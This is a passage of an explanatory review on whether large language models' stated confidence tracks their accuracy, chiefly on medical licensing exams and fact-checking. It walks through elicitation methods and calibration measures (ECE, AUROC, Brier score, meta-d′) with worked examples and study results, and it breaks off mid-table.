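# Confidence and accuracy in large language models: medical questions and fact-checking

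## What does it mean for a model to know when it is right?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a number for their confidence in an answer if a user asks for one. Researchers call that number stated confidence. It is useful only if it tends to be high when the answer is right and low when the answer is wrong. Researchers now study whether it does, and much of their work uses medical exams.

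Suppose a model taking a medical licensing exam picks option B with 95% confidence, but the correct answer is C. Similar cases appear in published research. Researchers gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o the Polish specialty exam in vascular surgery. It got the first question wrong and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* lists the ratings question by question. Four of the first 12 answers were wrong, and GPT-4o rated its confidence 5 on all four. The only one of those 12 answers that it rated below 5 was right. Over all 120 questions, GPT-4o got 73% right, and its confidence ratings were not strongly associated with whether it was right.

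One wrong answer given with 95% confidence is little evidence that a model's confidence is off, because a model that gives 95% to twenty answers should get about one of them wrong. A mismatch between confidence and accuracy shows only over many answers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models (ones anyone can download) on the Spanish residency exam. Their average confidence was between 91% and 99%, but their accuracy was between 62% and 76%. In contrast, *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5 was slightly below its accuracy on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

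### Where the number comes from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again, so a reply grows one token at a time. Developers train the network by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal parameters, often many billions of them, to improve the predictions. A network at this stage is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow an exam question with the answer or with more exam questions.

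Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, have people rate competing replies and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. They also reward it for correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics. All this makes the model far more useful, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that the confidence of post-trained models matches their accuracy less well than that of base models does. The ratings may be one cause. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) points out that people tend to prefer replies that don't hedge. A model trained on those preferences will hedge less.

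When a model writes "95%" in a reply, it generates those tokens like any others, because they are a likely continuation of a text in which someone has just answered an exam question and must say how confident they are. This process doesn't guarantee that the figure reflects anything about the answer. It could, though, because the same network computes both and may well hold usable information about how close the choice was. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the network does hold such information. Nine models answered about 2,500 American medical licensing questions. Their stated confidence was typically a multiple of five above 80%, whether the answer was right or wrong. The probability each model assigned to its answer letter distinguished right answers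 from wrong ones considerably better.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists use the word metacognition for judging one's own knowledge, which they call monitoring, and acting on that judgement, which they call control. A student who marks an answer as doubtful is monitoring, and returning to it later is control. A model's stated confidence of 40% is a product of monitoring, while declining to answer or asking for a missing lab result would be control.

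A model can misjudge how likely it is to be right, or fail to act on that judgement, and either failure can occur without the other. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that models often hold information that predicts whether they will succeed at a task but don't adjust their behaviour accordingly. A model that recommends a drug despite giving only 40% confidence in that answer may be a dangerous adviser even if the 40% is accurate.

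In this report, a model "knows" when it is right if its confidence is higher on the answers it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. This definition doesn't require a view on whether a model has an inner life. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, also sets the philosophical question aside and asks only whether confidence follows the strength of the evidence and the correctness of the answer.

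Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer particular items from six sets of questions. They then checked whether each model's yes-or-no judgements matched its own results better than they matched another model's, and found no good evidence that they did. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. This is a sense of difficulty rather than self-knowledge, much as a teacher can guess which questions a student will miss without having met the student. A sense of difficulty still helps someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it will presumably fail on a question that looks easy and that this particular model gets wrong. Moran and Whiting collected only yes-or-no judgements, so the result may not fully carry over to confidence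 given as percentages.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good or bad in two ways. Suppose Model A and Model B take the same 100-question exam and each gets 70 right.

Two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence, which matches its accuracy exactly but doesn't help a reader tell which 30 answers are wrong. Model B gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 95%. Its average confidence is nearly 98%, far above its accuracy, but a reader who noticed the pattern could separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly.

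Model A has perfect calibration, which is how closely confidence matches how often the model is right. Model B has perfect discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers. The names vary between fields. In *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for psychologists, Fleming and Lau (2014) call discrimination "sensitivity" and treat over- and underconfidence as "bias". Moran and Whiting use "calibration" to mean what this report calls discrimination.

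When a model has poor discrimination, filtering its answers by confidence does little to improve accuracy. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o answered 237 questions and gave high confidence to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A nurse who kept only the high-confidence answers would discard five answers and raise the share of right ones from 70% to 71%.

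A good exam score also doesn't show that a model knows when it is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Accuracy does limit discrimination, though. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses at random on every question and so is right only by luck. No amount of self-knowledge could help that person pick out the lucky answers. It is therefore at least plausible that those who know least about a subject are also the least able to notice how little they know.

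### Kruger and Dunning's students

That idea is famous from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which tested Cornell University undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar. For humour, the students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The students then estimated where they ranked among their peers. Over four studies, the bottom quarter ranked on average between the 10th and 13th percentiles, meaning they outscored only 10% to 13% of the others, but they placed themselves between the 53rd and 68th. The top quarter underestimated themselves. On the first logic test, they ranked at the 86th percentile but put their score at the 68th.

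Kruger and Dunning argued that in subjects like these, people need the same skill to produce a right answer as to recognise one. They tested this in their last study. After a ten-question logic test, half the students got a short lesson in the method, and then all of them reviewed their answers. Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Some of the original gap arises because a person at the bottom has little room to guess lower, and critics still dispute how much of it has any other cause.

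### Two versions for models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a study of programming questions, distinguishes two ways models might show the effect. Weaker models may be more overconfident than stronger ones, and a single model may be most overconfident in the subjects where it is weakest. The study measures overconfidence in both cases as average confidence minus accuracy.

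The 1999 study is famous for how students ranked themselves among their peers, which nobody in these comparisons asks a model to do. A less striking result from the same study is a closer human counterpart. Students in the bottom quarter on the first logic test thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, on average, but they had answered 9.6 correctly.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models on clinical questions in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, got 46% right with an average confidence of about 76%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 74% right with an average confidence of about 70%. These two results resemble the Cornell findings. But the larger Qwen2-72B got 58% right with an average confidence of 58%, while GPT-4 got 66% right and averaged 84%, so low accuracy alone can't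 explain the differences in overconfidence. Part of the difference may come from how each developer's models use the confidence scale, a caution that Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) give about their own comparison of six models in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*.

The same comparison is relevant to whether a single model is better calibrated on subjects where it is more accurate, although Boie and colleagues averaged over all six models. Accuracy and calibration were both best on questions about skin and worst in social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Nazzal found something similar on a smaller scale, asking the small model gpt-4.1-nano to decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive trouble caused by depression. Overall the model was underconfident, with 93.5% of its answers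 right and an average confidence of 78%. In moderately clear Alzheimer's cases with conflicting evidence, its accuracy fell to 44%, but its confidence fell only to 73%. The 44% is a rough figure because it comes from nine trials.

Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Because a subject in which a model is weak is a hard test for that model, the Dunning-Kruger pattern within a single model may just be the hard-easy effect.

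### Why medicine and fact-checking

Misplaced confidence does the most harm when the reader can't check the answer. Most readers would at least be suspicious of a reply from OpenAI's o1 model containing the false claim that there are specialised cuffs for measuring blood pressure on the forehead (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*). But a wrong choice between two plausible diagnoses would not make a patient suspicious. Steyvers and Peters note that people without expertise in a subject are worse at judging the expertise of others, and may be swayed by surface features such as the length of an answer or the absence of hedging. Fact-checking has this problem almost by definition, since people look up a claim because they don't already know whether it is true.

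Errors in both fields can also do harm. A false diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, and a false verdict can lend authority to a rumour or discredit an accurate report. A wrong answer is less dangerous when the model expresses doubt, because, as Nazzal argues, this leaves room for more tests or a human review. If the model states 95% confidence in the same answer, people have little reason to check it.

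Small models are cheap, which suits a group that checks thousands of claims on a small budget. Some can also run on a hospital's own computers, which keeps patient records on site. If weaker models are more overconfident, these users will be affected most, and they may not be able to tell from an exam score. Boie and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 88.6% of their medical questions correctly, compared with 91.1% for the full GPT-5, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was nearly 50% larger.

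## How is a model's confidence obtained and scored?

Boie and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini depended on how they obtained a confidence figure from each model and how they scored those figures against the answer key. Other researchers use different methods, so two papers can report different results for the same model without either being wrong.

### Asking for a number

The most direct method is to ask for an answer and a confidence rating in the same prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) told six models to answer each question and then rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

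Boie and colleagues first gave the model the question and its options, told it that it was an experienced physician, and asked for an explanation and a letter. In a second prompt, they repeated all of this, added the model's reply, and asked for only a score from 0 to 100. They asked the model to rate the "uncertainty" of the answer but defined 100 as "definitely certain", so a model could have read the scale backwards. This can't have happened often, since no model's average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 13 percentage points.

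A model can also rate its confidence before it answers. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) showed three OpenAI models 150 psychiatry questions with their answer options and had them rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to produce an accurate and relevant response. Such a rating can't reflect anything that comes up while the model works out its answer, but it could help a hospital decide in advance which questions to send to a person instead.

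Moore asked models to give a percentage for every option of a multiple-choice question, then took the option with the highest percentage as the model's answer and that percentage as its confidence. The percentages didn't always add up to 100, so Moore divided each one by their total. For example, 80%, 40%, 20% and 20% add up to 160%, so they become 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. This method shows how close the second choice was, but it only works for questions with a list of options. Moore left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the study had no rule for scoring them.

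Anyone who can send a model a prompt can use these four methods.

### Reading the model's own probabilities

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so when it answers a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look up the probability of each answer letter. Moore ignores all other tokens and rescales the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.60 and B, C and D have 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the total is 0.80, and A's rescaled token probability is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

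This works well because each option has a one-letter name. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that without such names, the probability of a right answer is split among its possible wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model could therefore be sure of the fact and still give every wording a low probability.

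Reasoning before the answer also distorts token probabilities. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. Moore asked the models to reason step by step, and therefore treats the token probabilities from that study as distorted. Outsiders can see these probabilities only if the model's developer or host allows it. Moore got usable ones from GPT-4o and two Llama models, but not from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

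For answers longer than one token, researchers need some way to combine the probabilities. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages their logarithms. For an answer of n tokens,

average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

where each p is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. Without the division by n, long answers would score lower just for being long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have an average log-probability of −0.34, equivalent to 0.71 per token. Cacioli calls this a measure of fluency. It is high when the wording comes naturally to the model, which is related to the answer being right but isn't the same thing.

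Kadavath and colleagues devised P(True) to get around the wording problem. The model first answers a question freely. It then receives a new prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and judges whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to A. The judgement is a single token however long the original answer was, so the method works on essays and computer programs as well as on names. It still needs access to token probabilities, and its results depend on the prompt. P(True) tended to stay close to 50% without worked examples, and was better calibrated when the prompt included 20 of them. The model has no explicit way of telling whether it wrote the proposed answer itself, so P(True) is closer to grading an answer than to introspection.

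The same researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The researchers call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They had a model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". This training requires access to the model's parameters, not just its probabilities. The labels can also mislead, since a model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time when asked to name a composite number (one that isn't prime) up to 100, and would appear to know the answer.

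### Asking again and again

Language models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Sample consistency measures a model's confidence in an answer by how often the model repeats it, so an answer given nine times out of ten gets a confidence of 90%. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one.

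Hanss and colleagues asked each question ten times and scored confidence as the variance of the shares of answers that the five options received. The score is 0.2, the maximum, if all ten answers are A, 0.12 if eight are A and two are B, and 0 if each option gets two answers. Higher scores mean more consistent answers, but they aren't probabilities, so nobody can check directly whether 0.12 is too high or too low.

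The ten answers weren't independent, either. From the second attempt on, the researchers included the model's earlier answers in the prompt to get more variation from a small number of runs. A model might repeat or drop an answer because it sees that it gave it before, so its consistency across attempts may not show how sure it was to begin with.

When answers are free text, researchers also have to decide which ones agree. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but a program that compares words would count them as different answers. Researchers can use human readers or another language model to match answers by meaning.

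### Reading hedges

Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, took confidence from models' replies because people who use chatbots to check facts rarely ask for a percentage. They gave nine models 5,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated true or false, mostly using prompts an ordinary user might type, such as the claim followed by "Is this true?" in the claim's own language. They machine-translated the replies to these prompts into English, and two annotators independently marked each reply as True, False or Other. Other covered replies that used words such as "probably" or "partly" or gave no clear verdict. The annotators mostly agreed, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

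Qazi and colleagues avoided the alternatives because they considered stated confidence too poorly calibrated, token probabilities unsuited to replies that can be worded in many ways, and P(True) unreliable for long replies. But a hedge is ambiguous too. A model may answer "partly true" because it is confident that the claim is mixed, and it may decline to give a verdict because its developer trained it to be careful about politics rather than because it is unsure.

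| Method | What comes out | Needs access to internals? | Works on free text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with the answer | A number per answer | No | Yes |
| Rating in a second turn | A number per answer | No | Yes |
| Rating before answering | A number per question | No (P(IK): yes, for training) | Yes |
| Percentages over all options | A number per option | No | No |
| Token probability | A probability per option or token | Yes | Only roughly, by averaging |
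| P(True) | A probability per answer | Yes | Yes |
| Sample consistency | Agreement among repeated answers | No | Yes, if someone can match the answers |
| Hedging or abstention | Definite verdict or not | No | Yes |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence and token probabilities measure different things. In Moore's comparison, token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the same models stated. A finding that a model is overconfident may therefore not hold under a different method of measuring confidence.

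### From confidence to a score

The main scores need two numbers for each answer: the confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The outcome is easy to determine on a multiple-choice exam, but free-text answers can be badly mismarked. After publishing two versions of the same analysis, Cacioli found that the marking program often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Those versions had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. After the correction, this pattern was weaker on one set of trivia questions and absent on the other.

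Suppose three imaginary models each answer 100 questions and get 75 right.

| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 60 answers (45 right), 70% on 40 (30 right) | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.202 |
| B | 75% on all 100 answers (75 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1875 |
| C | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |

The simplest score is the overconfidence gap:

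overconfidence gap = mean confidence − accuracy

Model A's mean confidence is 82%, so its gap is 7 percentage points. B and C both average 75% and have no gap. The trouble with this score is that overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids most of that by first sorting the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

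The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its sign. Model A was right on 75% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence, a difference of 0.15, and on 75% of those it gave with 70% confidence, a difference of 0.05. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. For models B and C, accuracy matches confidence in every bin, so their ECE is 0.

B is perfect by this measure, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. Someone with time to recheck 50 of its answers would have to pick them at random and would catch 12 or 13 of the 25 mistakes on average. With C, the same person could recheck the 50 answers with 60% confidence and catch 20 mistakes.

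AUROC measures this difference. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and asks how often the right one has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

All of Model B's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.50, the same as guessing. Model A also scores 0.50, because its answers at 90% confidence are right no more often than its answers at 70%. In 48% of Model C's pairs, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 60%. Another 44% are ties, which count half, so Model C scores 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

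AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". Fleming and Lau describe drawing the curve by taking each confidence level in turn as the cut-off for "high confidence", then plotting the share of right answers at or above it against the share of wrong answers at or above it. For C, a cut-off at 90% captures 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The area under the line through that point is again 0.70. *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that a general preference for high or low ratings doesn't affect this area. If C halved all its confidence figures, it would be severely underconfident, but its AUROC would still be 0.70.

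The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = mean of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. B's score of 0.1875 is what any model with 75% accuracy gets by giving every answer 75% confidence. A's score is 0.0145 worse because A is miscalibrated, and C's is 0.0225 better because C tends to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

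ECE can rank the less useful model higher. In an example from Cacioli, one model gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Another is right 80% of the time and gives 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first model has the lower (better) ECE, at 0 against 0.16, but the second has the lower (better) Brier score, at 0.074 against 0.09.

The Brier score depends heavily on how hard the test is. Always giving 50% scores 0.25 on any test, but a model that is nearly always right, or nearly always wrong, can easily do much better. Kadavath and colleagues saw this problem with small models that wrote computer programs. Almost all the programs were faulty, so the models could get a good Brier score just by giving every program a low probability of being right. Comparing Brier scores between an easy exam and a hard one is therefore of little use for measuring self-knowledge.

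### Why ECE is rarely zero

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an ECE above zero, because the number of answers it gets right varies by chance. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and has a 90% chance of being right on each. If it gets 87 right, its ECE is 0.03, and if it gets 92 right, its ECE is 0.02. ECE ignores the sign of these deviations, so they don't cancel out over many such tests, and the average ECE is about 0.024. With 1,000 answers per test, the average falls to about 0.008. If the 100 confidence figures differ slightly and the researcher sorts them into ten bins of ten, the average for 100 answers rises to about 0.07.

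Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed the same effect with a more realistic spread of confidence. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier on samples of 200 images a million times, and the standard calculation with 15 bins consistently gave a large error. The inflation is worst for well-calibrated models, which makes good models look more alike than they are. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE from 100 questions per medical specialty, and their averages ranged from 0.041 in the best specialty to 0.141 in the worst. Noise probably accounts for some of the 0.041 but should matter less for the 0.141, because chance deviations in both directions mostly cancel out when a model is very overconfident.

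Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased results than bins of equal width. They also recommend estimating the bias and subtracting it, and a method that uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes estimating the error on held-out answers so that noise can no longer inflate it.

Most papers still use simple bins, but the bins vary. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Moore used ten of equal width and an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. Wide bins can hide errors. If all of model A's answers fell into one bin, its overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 70% would partly cancel out, and its ECE would drop from 0.11 to 0.07.

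The choice of bins matters more because models tend to give round numbers. When Moore asked models to predict how long people would live, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Dai and Wang found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When ratings cluster like this, most bins are empty or nearly empty, and ECE depends on a handful of values.

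Many of those values also lie exactly on the edge between two bins. For example, a model might state 90% confidence in half its answers and get 97% of those right, then state 95% confidence in the other half and get 88% of those right. ECE is 0 if the researcher's rule puts 90% and 95% in the same bin, because the errors cancel out, but 0.07 if the rule puts 90% in the bin below.

### Scoring verdicts instead of percentages

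Qazi and colleagues had no percentages to score, only definite verdicts and the replies marked Other. They used these measures:

certainty rate = definite verdicts ÷ all claims

selective accuracy = correct definite verdicts ÷ all definite verdicts

If a model gives a verdict on 60 of 100 claims and 54 of those verdicts are correct, its certainty rate is 60% and its selective accuracy is 90%. Qazi and colleagues also report "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts every abstention as a success. The same model would score 94% on this measure, but a model that never gave a verdict would score 100%, so the score means little without the certainty rate.

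Numerical confidence can produce the same trade-off. If a fact-checking group published only answers with at least 80% confidence, model C would have a certainty rate of 50% and a selective accuracy of 90%. Model A would have a certainty rate of 60%, but its selective accuracy would be 75%, no better than its accuracy on all questions. None of model B's answers would be published.

Selective accuracy scores each model on a different set of claims, and a cautious model may give verdicts only on the easy ones. To check for this, Qazi and colleagues also compared models on the claims that all of them had answered. Certainty rate also differs from stated confidence. A model that gives a verdict on 88% of claims hasn't stated an 88% chance of being right on any of them, so subtracting its accuracy from its certainty rate doesn't yield an overconfidence gap.

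### Separating self-knowledge from skill

AUROC tends to rise with skill at the task, which is a problem when comparing strong and weak models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that a difference in AUROC between two models may therefore not reflect a difference in how well they judge their own answers. Psychologists had the same problem when studying people, and devised a measure called meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") to deal with it.

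The measure comes from signal detection theory. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that the model gets a noisy internal reading of how positive the sentence is and answers "positive" when the reading is above some cut-off. The readings for positive sentences form one bell curve and those for negative sentences form another. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′, and it measures skill:

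d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model classifies as positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it classifies as positive. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2.

A reading far from the cut-off is more likely to lead to a right answer than one close to it, so an ideal judge would base confidence on that distance. The more the two curves overlap, the more readings lie close to the cut-off, which is why a model's skill limits how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would have needed to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means the model used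 all the available information in its ratings, and Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that information.

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the". Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed from task to task but the M-ratio didn't, so the differences in AUROC came from skill at the tasks. DeepSeek judging positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

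Recent work cited by Servajean and Servajean disputes that the M-ratio is fully independent of skill. Still, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compares it with many alternatives and finds none clearly better.

The larger difficulty is that meta-d′ is designed for tasks with two possible answers. Cacioli argues that it has no proper meaning for open-ended questions. Researchers who apply it to such questions calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps the M-ratio near 1 however well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Dai and Wang report M-ratios between 0.62 and 0.92 on tests that include four-option questions and maths problems. The objection seems to apply to them, since they derive both quantities from the confidence ratings.

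Cacioli instead asks how much a reader's uncertainty about whether an answer is right shrinks on learning the confidence, as a fraction of the uncertainty at the start:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and I is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces it. Models A and B score 0, and C scores 0.11. Small samples inflate this measure too, so Cacioli shuffles the confidence figures, calculates the score that chance produces, and subtracts it.

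Medical exam questions usually have four or five options, so meta-d′ doesn't fit them well. When a strong model has a higher AUROC than a weak one on such an exam, part of the difference may be because the strong model knows more medicine.

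## Does stated confidence track accuracy on medical exam questions?

Models tend to state slightly higher confidence on the medical exam questions they get right than on the ones they get wrong. In most studies the difference is too small to help a reader find the wrong answers. Average confidence has moved closer to accuracy since 2024, partly because models now get more of the questions right.

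### Twelve models from 2024 or earlier

Omar and colleagues used 655 multiple-choice questions from 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice, for a total of 1,965, and two physicians who checked a sample found no change in clinical meaning. Because the rephrased versions test the same medical knowledge, the set is weaker evidence than 1,965 distinct questions would be. The 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, had to give the four options of each question confidence scores that added up to 100%.

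| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) | Confidence when right minus when wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | −4.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | −10.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7 | 68.5 | −3.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | 18.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | −6.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2 | 77.9 | 18.7 | −0.4 |
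| Gemini | 59.1 | 86.5 | 27.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 57.7 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 50.6 | 84.3 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 33.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 80.0 | 31.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | 29.5 | −1.9 |

The three most accurate models were underconfident by 3 to 11 points, and the four least accurate were overconfident by about 30 points or more.

The last column, the difference between a model's average confidence when right and when wrong, matters more to someone deciding which answers to trust. Llama-3-70B had the largest difference, at 5.9 points, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 5.4, for GPT-4o. Four models were slightly more confident on average when they were wrong. Individual ratings varied far more than these averages differed. GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the ratings for its right and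 wrong answers largely overlapped.

The paper doesn't report AUROC, but its means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. If each model's ratings followed bell curves, GPT-4o would score about 0.60 and Qwen2-7B about 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing. The other ten models would fall in between.

Other studies of models from this period found much the same. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2026), in *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types*, gave 300 gastroenterology questions to 48 models. The best calibrated ones, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, had an AUROC of about 0.6 and were still clearly overconfident. Bentegeac and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, each of four models gave high confidence to between 88% and 94% of its wrong answers on the Chinese nursing exam. For three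 of the four, confidence differed between right and wrong answers by more than chance would explain, but such a difference can still be too small to be useful in practice. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro gave high confidence to 204 of its 205 right answers and to 30 of its 32 wrong ones.

Whether a model appears overconfident also seems to depend on how it is asked for its confidence. GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points when it had to divide 100% among four options. On the nursing exam, it got 70% right and gave high confidence to 98% of its answers. Having to put a number on every option may well lower the confidence a model gives its top answer, but the exams also differ, so the way of asking may not explain the whole difference.

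### Did the less accurate models state higher confidence?

The best-known result from Omar and colleagues is that less accurate models tended to be more confident. They report a correlation of r = −0.40 (P = .001) between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence on the questions it got right. A correlation of −1 would mean that confidence falls in a perfect straight line as accuracy rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The P value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

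Recalculating from the paper's averages for the 12 models gives nearly the same correlation, r = −0.43, but a P value of about 0.17. If confidence and accuracy were unrelated, about one in six sets of 12 models would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.80 to +0.20, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong inverse relationship to a weak positive one.

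The published P value probably comes from treating each model in each specialty as a separate case. According to the paper's methods, the correlation is "across models and medical fields", and 12 models in five specialties give 60 pairs of accuracy and confidence. With 60 independent pairs, r = −0.40 has a P value of about 0.0015, close to the published figure.

The model-specialty pairs aren't independent. A model that usually states about 85% confidence will do so in both surgery and psychiatry, so testing it in five specialties mostly measures the same tendency five times. The 12 models aren't independent of each other either, because they include three from OpenAI's GPT series, three from the Llama family, and two each from Claude and Qwen2.

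Less accurate models may still tend to be more confident. The four least accurate models all averaged at least 75% confidence, and the three most accurate all averaged 70% or less. The pattern is less clear in the middle of the table, where Gemini and Qwen2-72B had nearly the same accuracy but differed by 29 points in mean confidence. The correlation is therefore suggestive at best, and more evidence is needed to show that weaker models are worse at recognizing their own errors.

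### Asking before the answer

Hanss and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to rate their chances of answering correctly before they answered each of 150 psychiatry questions. The ratings were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
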